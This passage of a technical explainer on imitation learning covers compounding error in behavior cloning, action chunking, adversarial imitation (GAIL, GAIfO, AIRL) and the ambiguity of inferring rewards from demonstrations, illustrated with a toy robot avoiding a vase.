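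Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no learner that can query the demonstrator does better than plain cloning with the same number of runs, apart from a constant factor. In that worst case, the learner keeps meeting states it has never seen and can't tell what any action will do there. A learner that knows the environment's dynamics can do better.

### Does a longer task have to be harder?

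The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given and does not predict how low it will be after training on complete demonstrations, which can make a large difference. Ross and Bagnell supported their bound with an example in which a policy with error rate ε does as badly as the bound allows. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning would never produce that policy, because cloning solves the example perfectly after a single demonstration.

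In 2024, Dylan Foster and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, cloning with log loss has a guarantee that doesn't get worse as the task gets longer. A simplified case shows why this is possible. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, each with one fixed action per state, and one of them is the demonstrator's. Log loss rules out any candidate that disagrees with a demonstration at even one step, because that candidate gives the recorded action a probability of zero.

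A candidate that would depart from the demonstrator's behavior somewhere in 5% of runs has a 0.95²⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.000035, of agreeing with 200 demonstrations from start to finish. Even if 999 of the candidates are that bad or worse, the chance that any of them survives is at most about 3.5%. So training almost certainly leaves only policies that follow the demonstrator all the way through in more than 95% of runs. This result doesn't depend on the number of steps, because the extra steps in a longer demonstration give training more chances to catch a bad policy as well as giving the policy more chances to go wrong.

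The argument needs three assumptions. The candidate policies must include the demonstrator's. The number of candidates must not grow with the length of the task, which is reasonable if the same policy applies at every step. The total points available in a run must also be fixed, for example one point for success. If a point can be lost at every step, a run of T steps that goes wrong can lose up to T points, so the loss grows in proportion to the length. Rajaraman and colleagues get quadratic growth because their setting allows a point to be lost at each step and the right action in a state to differ from one step to the next, so there is more to learn in a longer task.

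### Continuous actions bring the problem back

The drift can be worse when actions are continuous, as they are for a robot arm or a car. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for some tasks the error in use is exponentially larger than the error on the demonstrations. The factor grows at least as fast as 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. At that rate, the factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

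These tasks look easy because the demonstrator follows a smooth, non-random rule and the dynamics are *stable*, meaning the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly. The result covers every method that learns only from recordings, including ones that use reward, as long as the policy it produces is simple. A simple policy bases its action only on the current state, changes that action smoothly as the state changes, and adds the same amount of randomness in every state, if any.

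The proof uses two possible worlds that the learner can't tell apart. Here is a cut-down version, with *x* for a robot's distance from its line and *u* for its steering:

- In world A, the next distance is 0.6x + u, and the demonstrator steers u = −0.5x.
- In world B, someone has wired the steering backwards, so the next distance is 0.6x − u, and the demonstrator steers u = +0.5x.

In its own world, each demonstrator cuts the distance to a tenth at every step. But if the robot uses A's rule in world B, the next distance is 0.6x + 0.5x = 1.1x, so the robot moves further away at every step. After 100 steps, the distance has grown about 14,000-fold. If the demonstrators start on the line and stay on it, their recordings never show which way they would correct.

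Not steering would be safe in both worlds, since the distance would then shrink to 0.6x. In the full proof, a policy that does nothing fails because it wouldn't match the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues also ran several learned policies on a system of this kind, and all of them ended up further off than random steering or no steering.

### Why both theorems are true

Foster's guarantee depends on matching actions exactly. A policy can do this when the action is a chess move or a word. But if the demonstrator steers at 12.3 degrees and the policy at 12.3004, the actions don't match. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner with *n* examples of a smooth function can get within about 1/n of the right value everywhere and still, in the worst case, be exactly right almost nowhere. In the calculation with 1,000 candidates, every policy that training could realistically find would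 then depart from the demonstrator in 100% of runs, and the guarantee would give no useful bound.

Rounding the angles to whole degrees would make exact matches possible again, but rounding introduces small errors that can also grow exponentially.

The theorem about continuous actions covers the worst case, and the paper also describes ways around it. Plain cloning does well if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover the states around the usual path. A more complex policy can also help, such as a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and gradually removes the noise to produce an action. But if the dynamics are unstable, as with a robot that falls over unless it keeps correcting its balance, the paper proves that there are tasks on which every method that learns only from recordings of the demonstrator fails, whatever kind of policy it uses.

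### Two remedies

Robot engineers were already using a partial remedy called *action chunking*. The policy predicts the next *k* actions from one observation of the scene, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the next observation. Nearly every large robot-training effort since 2023 has used action chunking.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough chunks keep errors from growing exponentially when the dynamics are stable on their own. Within a chunk, the policy can't react to its own small errors, so it can't make them worse the way the wrong steering rule did, and the stable dynamics have time to shrink them. Many robot arms meet this condition because the policy only sets where the hand should go, and a fast built-in controller moves it there and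 corrects for disturbances.

For dynamics that aren't stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions during some of the recordings. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the recording includes the demonstrator's corrections. This gives much of the benefit of DAgger without repeated queries to the demonstrator. In a simulation of a running robot, enough noise worked about as well as the methods that rely on such queries. With a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than those methods, partly because a bad early policy leads DAgger to collect the demonstrator's labels for unhelpful states.

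### Why does chunking work?

The most common explanation has been that chunking shortens the task. A policy that decides once every 10 steps makes 10 decisions in 100 steps, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues tested this explanation with *delayed* policies in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026). A delayed policy makes a new decision at every step, so the task is no shorter, but it bases each decision on what the camera showed several steps earlier.

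These are success rates in simulation. The "random delay" policy picks a different delay at every step.

| Tasks | Current view, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
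| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay does about as well as chunking or better, which is hard to explain if chunking works by shortening the task. On the Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay does worse than chunking, and much worse on Tool Hang. But the random-delay policy, which also decides at every step, comes close to chunking on every task. On three tasks with a real robot arm, a fixed delay again generally does worse than chunking, while random delays do as well or better.

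An old image can help partly because people don't act only on what is in front of them. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators reached the handle, paused for several steps and then pulled. Nothing visible changed during the pause, so a policy that sees only the current image can't determine whether the pause has just begun or is nearly over. It learns to choose between waiting and pulling at random, with some probability of each. An image from before the pause provides that timing information. Across Libero-90, the image from ten steps (half a second) earlier predicted the demonstrator's action best.

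Giving the policy its whole history would also solve this, but such policies usually perform badly. Lazzati and colleagues blame the amount of data they need. (Another known problem is that a policy may learn just to repeat its previous action.)

These pauses can't be the whole explanation, since chunking also helped on tasks where the current image predicted the action almost as well as an older one. Lazzati and colleagues offer a second reason: an earlier state has had less time to drift from the demonstrations, so it is more like the states the policy was trained on. They prove that using earlier states slows compounding error when the dynamics are smooth and the policy can predict the demonstrator's later actions well. Deciding from the current state can multiply the error by up to 2ᴴ in *H* steps, while the limit for a chunk of *k* steps is about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and *k*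 = 10, that is 26 billion instead of about 10³⁰. Both numbers are extremely large worst cases, but the limit for a delay of *k* steps is the same as for a chunk.

The remaining advantage of chunking seems to come from variation in the policy's errors from one step to the next. A policy trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from the current image, the previous one and earlier ones, so its errors vary much as they would if several separately trained policies took turns. Using several separately trained policies on top of chunking raised success on Tool Hang from 75.2% to 87.6%, and on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5%.

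These results fit fairly well with the stability argument of Zhang and colleagues, because a delayed policy also reacts slowly to its own latest errors. They count against the idea that a shorter task is what matters, at least for robots that act 15 to 20 times a second. At 50 to 60 actions a second, delayed policies couldn't match chunking until the actions were grouped in fives. People don't revise their movements that fast, so several recorded actions in a row may belong to a single decision.

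### When is it worth asking?

If noisy demonstrations can replace DAgger's questions, and cloning with log loss doesn't get worse as tasks get longer when actions are discrete, it isn't obvious why we would query the demonstrator. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) identify one case where querying helps, which is when the learner is too limited to represent the demonstrator's policy. This is common when developers train a small model to copy a large one, and it violates the first assumption behind Foster's guarantee.

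A limited learner may not need the whole policy. Suppose the demonstrator in the toy room passes the vase on the north side some days and on the south side other days, following a complicated rule about the weather. A clone has to learn that rule. But if both routes are equally good, the value of each move doesn't depend on the weather, so a function for these values can be much simpler. This function is Q from the previous section, except that it now assumes the demonstrator takes over after the first move.

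Viano and colleagues' method, OVI, can't measure these values directly because it observes no reward. It starts with a set of candidate value functions that includes the right one. For each step of the task in turn, the learner acts up to that step, and the demonstrator shows what to do in the states reached. OVI then searches the set for the function that rates the demonstrator's choices furthest above the learner's, and raises the probability that the learner takes the actions this function rates highly. After many repetitions, no function in the set rates the demonstrator much above the learner. That includes the right function, so the learner must be doing nearly as well as the demonstrator.

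This can't work efficiently from recordings alone. Viano and colleagues prove that even with two candidate value functions and a two-step task, any method without queries may need a number of demonstrations that grows with the number of states. A learner that matches the demonstrator's reward by other routes will reach states the demonstrations don't cover, and it needs to query someone about them.

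In the experiments, the demonstrator was a network with 64 units per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. With 64, cloning and DAgger did well in all four simulated environments. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI still did well with only two units per layer. DAgger also queries the demonstrator, so querying wasn't enough by itself. Querying helped small learners most when they aimed for the demonstrator's reward instead of its exact actions.

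In another test, in an artificial environment with a huge number of equally good policies, OVI soon earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator, but its trajectories stayed as different from the demonstrator's as they were at the start. DAgger's trajectories became more similar, but its reward caught up much more slowly. OVI's freedom to act differently from the demonstrator is an advantage if the candidate value functions cover everything that matters. If all of them ignore the vase, nothing makes OVI keep the detour, even if the demonstrator takes it every time.

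## What can a demonstration teach besides its actions?

A recording of the detour shows where the demonstrator went and is evidence of what the demonstrator wanted. State-only imitation learns from the route alone, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward that explains the route and that another agent can then learn to maximize. Both methods lie between copying actions and reaching an end state, and they share much of their mathematics.

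### Counting visits

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is how often the policy visits each state, or each pair of state and action. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it for pairs as

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

where the sum runs over all time steps *t*, and γ makes later visits count for less, as it did for later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the start of the detour counts 1, the next square 0.9 and the one after that 0.81. Every state with a broken vase counts 0. For a robot that takes the short route, the state (3, 2, broken) counts 0.81, so its occupancy measure differs from the demonstrator's.

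We can calculate a policy's expected total reward by multiplying its occupancy measure ρ(s, a) by the reward for each state-action pair and adding up the products. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected total, whatever the reward is. A learner that matches the demonstrator's measure will do as well as the demonstrator without knowing the reward.

An occupancy measure over states and actions determines the policy in the states the policy visits. A learner that matches the demonstrator's measure perfectly has therefore copied the demonstrator's policy in those states, as a perfect clone would. When the match is imperfect, the methods differ because occupancy matching, unlike cloning, also accounts for where the learner goes. If the robot strays onto (2, 2), training by occupancy matching pushes it back toward its lane.

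### Fooling a classifier

Nobody can list the occupancy of every state for a walking robot. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL (short for the title of their paper), compares samples instead:

1. Let the policy act, and record its pairs of state and action.
2. Train a classifier D to tell these pairs from the demonstrator's. Its output is the probability that a pair came from the learner.
3. Give the policy a reward of −log D(s, a), which is higher for pairs that look like the demonstrator's, and improve the policy a little by reinforcement learning.
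4. Go back to step 1.

The classifier tries to maximize the following expression, and the policy tries to minimize it:

E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − D(s, a))]

The best classifier outputs D, the learner's share of the visits to each pair. If the learner makes one move three times as often as the demonstrator, D is 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. If it makes another move a third as often, D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. The learner then makes the first move less often and the second more often. Once the visits match, D is 0.5 everywhere and the classifier does no better than chance.

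Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to moving a humanoid body. Each demonstration had about 50 steps. On the harder physical tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got above 60% of that level. Cloning needed less data on one simple task, reaching for a point with an arm.

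However, training GAIL took many simulator steps, about as many as training the demonstrator policy on the true reward had taken. GAIL has to find the right action by trial and error, whereas in DAgger the demonstrator can supply it.

### What the classifier gets as input

Suppose the robot's job is to drive laps around the vase, visiting each of the eight surrounding squares once per lap. It spends an eighth of its time on each square whether it goes clockwise or counterclockwise. A classifier that gets one state at a time can't distinguish the two directions, even though they require different actions on every square.

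A classifier that gets two successive states can identify the clockwise robot, because only that robot goes from (2, 3) to (3, 3). Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, warn that matching single states may fail on cyclic tasks like this one. Their method, GAIfO, works like GAIL, except that the classifier gets pairs of successive states and no actions.

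Different actions can also produce the same recorded pair of states. Suppose the robot has a second set of four commands that make the same moves while sounding a horn, and the designers record only the robot's position and the vase. The recorded states are then the same whether or not the robot honks.

| Input to the classifier | Clockwise or counterclockwise? | Silent or honking? |
|---|---|---|
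| State and action | Can tell | Can tell |
| Two successive states | Can tell | Can't tell |
| One state | Can't tell | Can't tell |

Torabi and colleagues accept that several policies can produce the same transitions, since they want the learner to have the same effect on the environment as the demonstrator. This is reasonable if the recorded state includes every effect that anyone cares about. If it omits sound, for example, a learner could match the demonstrator's transitions while honking a horn that disturbs the neighbors.

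In simulation, GAIfO did about as well as GAIL, although it wasn't given the demonstrator's actions. It also did much better than a method that rewarded the learner for being close to where the demonstrator had been at the same moment. That method did badly on a task that only required keeping a double pendulum upright, perhaps because it rewarded matching the demonstrator's position at each moment when any upright position would do. For camera images, Torabi and colleagues gave the networks several frames in a row, since a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. With images, GAIfO did worse than the demonstrator, which had exact measurements of the state, but as well as an agent that learned from images with the true reward.

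A single state may still be the better input if the learner can't make the demonstrator's transitions. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of state-only methods, gives the example of a slow robot that imitates a fast one. The slow robot can pass through the same places but can't cover as much ground in one step. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) still uses pairs of states, but weights each demonstrated transition by how feasible it seems from the robot's own experience.

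### What it costs to leave out the actions

Suppose the robot in the toy room has four unlabeled buttons instead of commands for north, south, east and west. No number of films of the detour will show which button does what, so the robot has to find out by pressing them.

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, study a learner that gets only features of the demonstrator's behavior, such as the states visited. They construct a world with two states, one of which is good. Unlimited data shows the learner exactly how much time the demonstrator spends in each state, and so which state is good, but not which action leads there. They prove that the learner needs a number of trials proportional to 1/ε² to get within ε of the demonstrator's performance, so purely offline learning, with no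 trials, is impossible. Cloning needs no trials because the recordings include the actions.

Leaving out the actions also increases the number of examples a learner needs, even if it can practice as much as it likes. When the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state and the data include its actions, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Without actions, it grows in proportion to 1/ε². Ignoring constant factors, an error of 1% requires 100 examples with actions and 10,000 without. To prove this, Moulin and colleagues use a demonstrator that spends only slightly more than half its time in the good state. Identifying that state is then like working out which way a nearly fair coin is biased.

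### Guessing the missing actions

After pressing its buttons a few hundred times, the robot could label the film with actions itself. It could do this with an *inverse dynamics model*, which takes two successive states and predicts the action that led from one to the other. An earlier method by Torabi and colleagues, *behavioral cloning from observation* (BCO), trains such a model on the agent's own exploration, uses it to infer the demonstrator's actions, and then trains the agent to imitate them.

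The best possible guess about which action produced a transition depends on how the explorer behaved, because the correct probability of an action is the share of such transitions that the explorer made with that action. If the robot honked during 80% of its practice moves, the model will assign an 80% probability of honking to each move the demonstrator made silently.

Cloning the guessed actions also brings back compounding error, and the model's mistakes add to it. In Torabi and colleagues' tests, BCO did very well at keeping the double pendulum upright but badly at swinging a pendulum up, hopping and walking.

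A robot that can't practice may still have old recordings of its own actions and a few films of someone doing the task well. The impossibility result doesn't rule out learning in this case, because the old recordings show what the robot's actions do. Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets* that the usual methods are still fragile here. Errors in an inverse dynamics model carry over to the cloned policy. A classifier can overfit when data are scarce, and reinforcement learning then treats the classifier's errors as part of the true reward.

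Their method, DILO, uses neither. It learns a function V(s, s′) that scores how well moving from *s* to *s′* serves the aim of matching the demonstrator's visits in the long run. The next state can stand in for the missing action because it depends on that action. DILO then trains the policy to copy the robot's own recorded actions, weighting each one by e^(τV). With τ = 1, an action that led to a transition with V = 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one that led to a transition with V = 0. DILO generally outperformed earlier methods in simulation and on a real robot.

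All these methods treat the demonstrator as the standard to reach. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, also infer the missing actions, but they give their agent a true reward too. The agent follows the demonstrator only while that seems better than using its own judgment, so a mediocre demonstrator can speed up learning without limiting how well the agent eventually performs. In their experiments, the agent received up to 130% more reward than one that learned without a demonstrator.

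### Inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of how people act on what they want. The simplest model assumes that they always take the best action, but then a single slip would rule out the true reward. The *maximum causal entropy* model allows for slips. It assumes that the demonstrator's policy maximizes

E[Σ γᵗ (r + α · H(π(· | sₜ)))]

Here H is the *entropy* of the choice of action, which measures how unpredictable the choice is, and α sets how much that unpredictability counts. The entropy is "causal" because it measures how unpredictable each action is given only what has happened so far. Under this model, better actions are more likely but not certain. For a single choice between two routes with α = 1, the odds of taking the better route are *e* to the power of the difference in total reward.

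Suppose the demonstrator crosses the room ten times, with a new vase whenever one is needed. Nine times it takes the six-move detour, and once it takes the four-move route through the vase. To keep things simple, assume that these are the only two routes and that later rewards count in full. The reward is *m* for each move plus *b* for breaking the vase. The odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so

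6m − (4m + b) = 2m − b = 2.2

One solution is m = 0 and b = −2.2. On this reading, the demonstrator doesn't mind walking and dislikes broken vases.

With more states and routes, a computer has to search for the reward. It looks for the one that maximizes

E_demonstrator[r] − max(E_π[r] + H(π))

where E is now the expected total over a run, and the maximum is over all policies π. In words, this is the demonstrator's total minus the best total that any policy could get, with its entropy as a bonus.

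Often the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, such as the number of moves and whether the vase broke. The computer adjusts each weight by comparing how much of that feature the demonstrator and the current learner accumulate. If the learner breaks the vase in 60% of runs and the demonstrator in 10%, the difference is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so the computer lowers the weight for breakage. The search stops when the totals agree, which in this example means the learner breaks the vase in 10% of runs and averages 5.8 moves, as the demonstrator did.

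This property, *feature matching*, guarantees that if the demonstrator's true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the learner earns as much of it as the demonstrator does, even if the inferred weights are wrong. Of all the policies that match, the method picks the most random one, so it doesn't add preferences that matching the features doesn't require. But Ho and Ermon point out that such methods can fail if no weighted sum of the features explains the demonstrator's behavior. In their tests, two feature-based methods did worse than random actions on a simulated four-legged robot.

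They also proved how this relates to GAIL. If the reward can be any function of state and action, each state-action pair is in effect its own feature, so matching all the feature totals means matching the whole occupancy measure. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning then gives the same result as occupancy matching. GAIL learns the policy directly, and by the end its classifier gives every pair the same reward. This is why *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't count it as a full form of inverse reinforcement learning.

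Inferring a reward takes a lot of computation because each change to the reward requires more reinforcement learning. One shortcut is to start practice runs in states from the demonstrations, so the learner doesn't have to search for them. But this can mislead a learner that lacks the demonstrator's abilities. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give the example of a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't reach that point. They show that adding starting states from other data, such as less skilled demonstrations, helps if these cover the states that the learner's best achievable policy would visit.

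### Many rewards for the same behavior

The equation 2m − b = 2.2 has other solutions. With m = 1.1 and b = 0, the demonstrator enjoys walking and doesn't care about the vase. Both rewards predict nine detours in ten. To find out which is right, we could take the vase away and watch again. A demonstrator who wanted to protect the vase would now take either route equally often, while one who enjoyed walking would still prefer the longer route.

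*Potential shaping* produces such alternatives systematically. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward *r* for a move from *s* to *s′* with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a world has three states: a start, a hall and a door. The agent can reach the door directly or through the hall, and the run ends at the door. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(start) = 2, Φ(hall) = 20 and Φ(door) = 0.

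| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to hall | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 |
| Hall to door | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Start to door | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 3 |

Under the original reward, the route through the hall is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the direct route is worth 5. Under the shaped reward, they are worth 16 + 0.9 × (−10) = 7 and 3, respectively. Shaping lowers both totals by Φ(start) = 2, so the hall is still better by 4 and the agent behaves as before. The hall's potential cancels out because the agent gains 0.9 × 20 on entering and loses 20 one step later, which is discounted to 0.9 × 20. Yet the original reward describes an agent that wants to reach the door, while the shaped reward describes one that likes entering the hall and hates leaving it.

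*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies exactly which changes to a reward function leave behavior the same under the maximum causal entropy model. The only such changes are shaping and moving reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the average the same. For example, if a move leads to either of two squares with equal probability, a reward of 5 on both squares produces the same behavior as 10 on one and 0 on the other. Even perfect observation of a demonstrator leaves more than one possible reward function, but all of them rank every policy in the same order, so the ambiguity is harmless in that environment. The model that assumes the demonstrator always chooses perfectly leaves more ambiguity, because two reward functions can agree on the best policy and rank all the others differently.

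### Clumsy, or fond of broken vases?

All of this assumes that the demonstrator tends to choose the route it prefers. The demonstrator broke the vase in one crossing out of ten, and the model treats this as a mistake. But a demonstrator that likes broken vases (b = +2.2) and chooses the route it likes less nine times out of ten would produce the same recordings.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general argument. They describe a person as a pair of a reward and a *planner* that turns the reward into a policy. Any reward is compatible with any behavior, since we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior. Watching the demonstrator in more environments can settle whether they enjoy walking, but it may not settle which pair is correct. If we know nothing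 about the planner, then for any policy a machine might follow, there is a possible reward on which its shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy and reward.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Several absurd pairs are very short once we have a program for the person's behavior:

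- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

They argue that a sensible account of a person's aims and biases would be longer than these. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any such account gives another of about the same length with the opposite aims.

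The sensible account may not be longer than the absurd ones. Human aims and biases are complicated, but so is human behavior, and each absurd pair has to contain a program for all of it. The shortest such program might work by representing the person's aims and how they pursue them, in which case the sensible account could be the simplest. The argument may also prove too much. One could construct an absurd theory of physics in the same way, in which the universe began empty and its only law is a list of everything that happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

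The reversed account is harder to dismiss. It differs from the sensible one by little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can favor the sensible one only slightly. Recordings can't help choose between them because both predict the same behavior. The choice doesn't matter for predicting what the person will do, but it is crucial for a machine that is supposed to give the person what they want, since it would protect vases under one account and break them under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to build in some assumptions about what counts as a mistake. People seem to share such assumptions already, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

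### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

In practice, designers usually assume that people are roughly rational in the way the entropy model describes. Nobody thinks this is exactly true, so Skalse and Abate asked how much harm a small error in the assumption does. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the two rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

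An error in α does no harm. In the vase example, if the designers assume α = 2 when it is really 1, they get b = −4.4 instead of −2.2, which is the same preference on a different scale.

Even a small error in the discount γ can lead a learner to infer a reward that favors the wrong behavior. In the three-state world, suppose the demonstrator's γ is 0.91 but the learner assumes 0.9. The learner sees the demonstrator go through the hall and infers a reward from that. One reward that fits is the shaped one with Φ(hall) = 1,000, which gives 898 for entering the hall, −990 for going on to the door and 3 for the direct route. At γ = 0.9, the route through the hall is worth 898 − 891 = 7, so it beats the direct route. At 0.91, it is worth 898 − 900.9 = −2.9, so the same reward favors the direct route, which the demonstrator didn't take.

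Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed γ or dynamics can put the inferred reward about half the maximum distance from the true one. A small error in the estimate of the demonstrator's policy, which is unavoidable with a limited number of recordings, can lead to nearly the opposite reward. For example, under the entropy model, a person who cares very slightly about keeping vases whole and a person who cares very slightly about breaking them both act almost at random.

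These results describe worst cases. The theorem about γ shows that a badly wrong reward can fit the data, but a program biased toward small numbers would be unlikely to pick 898 and −990. Designers can restrict the candidate rewards, for example to those that depend only on the state, which may also help a reward carry over to new surroundings. The restriction helps only if the true reward is still among the candidates.

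How much a wrong reward matters also depends on what it is used for. As Skalse and Abate point out, someone who only wants to reproduce the demonstrator's behavior doesn't need to know the demonstrator's real reasons. A robot that has inferred from the nine detours that the demonstrator loves walking will spare the vase about as often as the demonstrator did, as long as the vase stays where it is. If someone moves the vase into the northern lane, the robot has no reason to avoid it.

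## Which form still works when the body or the surroundings change?

Moving the vase changes the room's dynamics. A reward that explained the demonstrator's behavior in the old room, such as one for walking, can then mislead a robot in the new one. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) asked which learned rewards avoid this problem. They call a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under any dynamics.

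Suppose a cart stands between a charger and a puddle. The left button takes it to the charger, the right button takes it to the puddle, and either way it rolls back to the middle. The true reward is +1 at the charger and −1 in the puddle. A reward of +1 for pressing left and −1 for pressing right would produce the same behavior. But if someone swaps the buttons' wiring, a cart trained on the reward for pressing buttons drives into the puddle every time.

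Fu and colleagues use a three-state world like this one to prove that when the true reward depends on the state alone, a learned reward can be correct under all dynamics only if it also depends on the state alone. They also prove a converse. Suppose the true reward r and the learned reward r′ both depend only on the state and lead to the same best policy in one environment. Then they can differ only by shaping:

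r′(s) = r(s) + γf(s′) − f(s)

where *f* is some function of the state. Neither reward depends on the action, so f(s′) can't depend on it either. That means *f* has the same value at every state the agent can reach in one step from *s*. If these groups of next states overlap enough to connect every state with every other, *f* is the same everywhere. The learned reward is then the true reward plus a constant, and in a task that never ends, a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

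### What the conditions exclude

The states have to connect, and in the toy room they don't. If we color the floor like a chessboard, every move is between a white square and a black one, so white squares never connect with black ones. Suppose γ is 0.9 and we add a bonus of 10 on every white square and a penalty of 9 on every black one. A robot that has to keep moving forever gets a total of 10 from this addition if it starts on white and 0 if it starts on black, whatever route it takes. No demonstration could reveal that the addition is wrong. But a new robot that can stand still would have a good reason to stay on a white square. If the original robot could also wait in place, all the squares would connect and the problem would disappear.

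The proof works for deterministic dynamics but has a gap for random dynamics, which the theorem as stated also covers. If the wind blows the robot to a random square whatever action it takes, all the squares connect, but we can't infer the robot's reward from its behavior.

The true reward must also depend only on the state. A demonstrator who dislikes the horn, or wants to save electricity, cares about actions. A state-only reward can capture this only if the state includes noise or battery level.

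### A moved wall and two disabled legs

The method that Fu and colleagues built on this, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), resembles GAIL, but its classifier has a form that preserves a reward. The classifier estimates the probability that a move came from the demonstrator as

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here *f* is a learned score and π is the learner's own policy. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but that now requires e^f to equal the probability of the action. So an action the demonstrator takes 80% of the time has a score of −0.22, and one it takes 20% of the time has −1.61. The function *h* can absorb the shaping, which leaves *g* as the reward to take to a new environment.

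In one test, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way around a wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward produced policies that consistently reached the goal. With rewards that also depended on actions, the point took the old path, which the wall now blocked.

In another test, a four-legged robot learned to run, and then the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the damaged body, a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and one trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3. With AIRL's reward, the robot turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, which nobody had demonstrated. A policy that GAIL had copied from the demonstrations scored −58.8 and didn't move forward, although it had been nearly optimal with the original body.

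This comparison favors the reward, because the copied policy, unlike the other two, was not trained on the damaged body. But robots trained on the damaged body with rewards from competing methods also failed to move forward.

Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the body and surroundings stay the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1839.8 when the reward could also depend on actions. The loss was much smaller on the other three tasks. For example, the four-legged robot scored 1089.3 with the state-only reward and 1238.6 with the other.

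In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) called the state-only assumption too strict and found that AIRL's state-only reward could also fail to transfer. They learned rewards under normal gravity, then trained new policies under gravity ranging from about half to nearly twice normal. After each update, they checked whether the policy's performance had moved in the same direction under the learned reward as under the true reward. For AIRL's state-only reward, the directions matched in only 29% to 61% of updates, depending on the task.

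Luo and colleagues identify forgetting as one cause. Late in training, the classifier mostly compares the demonstrator with a skilled learner, so it gets worse at scoring a beginner's behavior. In an experiment with GAIL, the final classifier gave clumsy runs higher rewards than good ones. They therefore average classifiers saved throughout training. They also let the reward depend on actions but remove information about what the next state will be. Agreement rose to between 91% and 94%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers all possible dynamics, including swapped wires, and only gravity changed here.

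### When the learner can't follow the path

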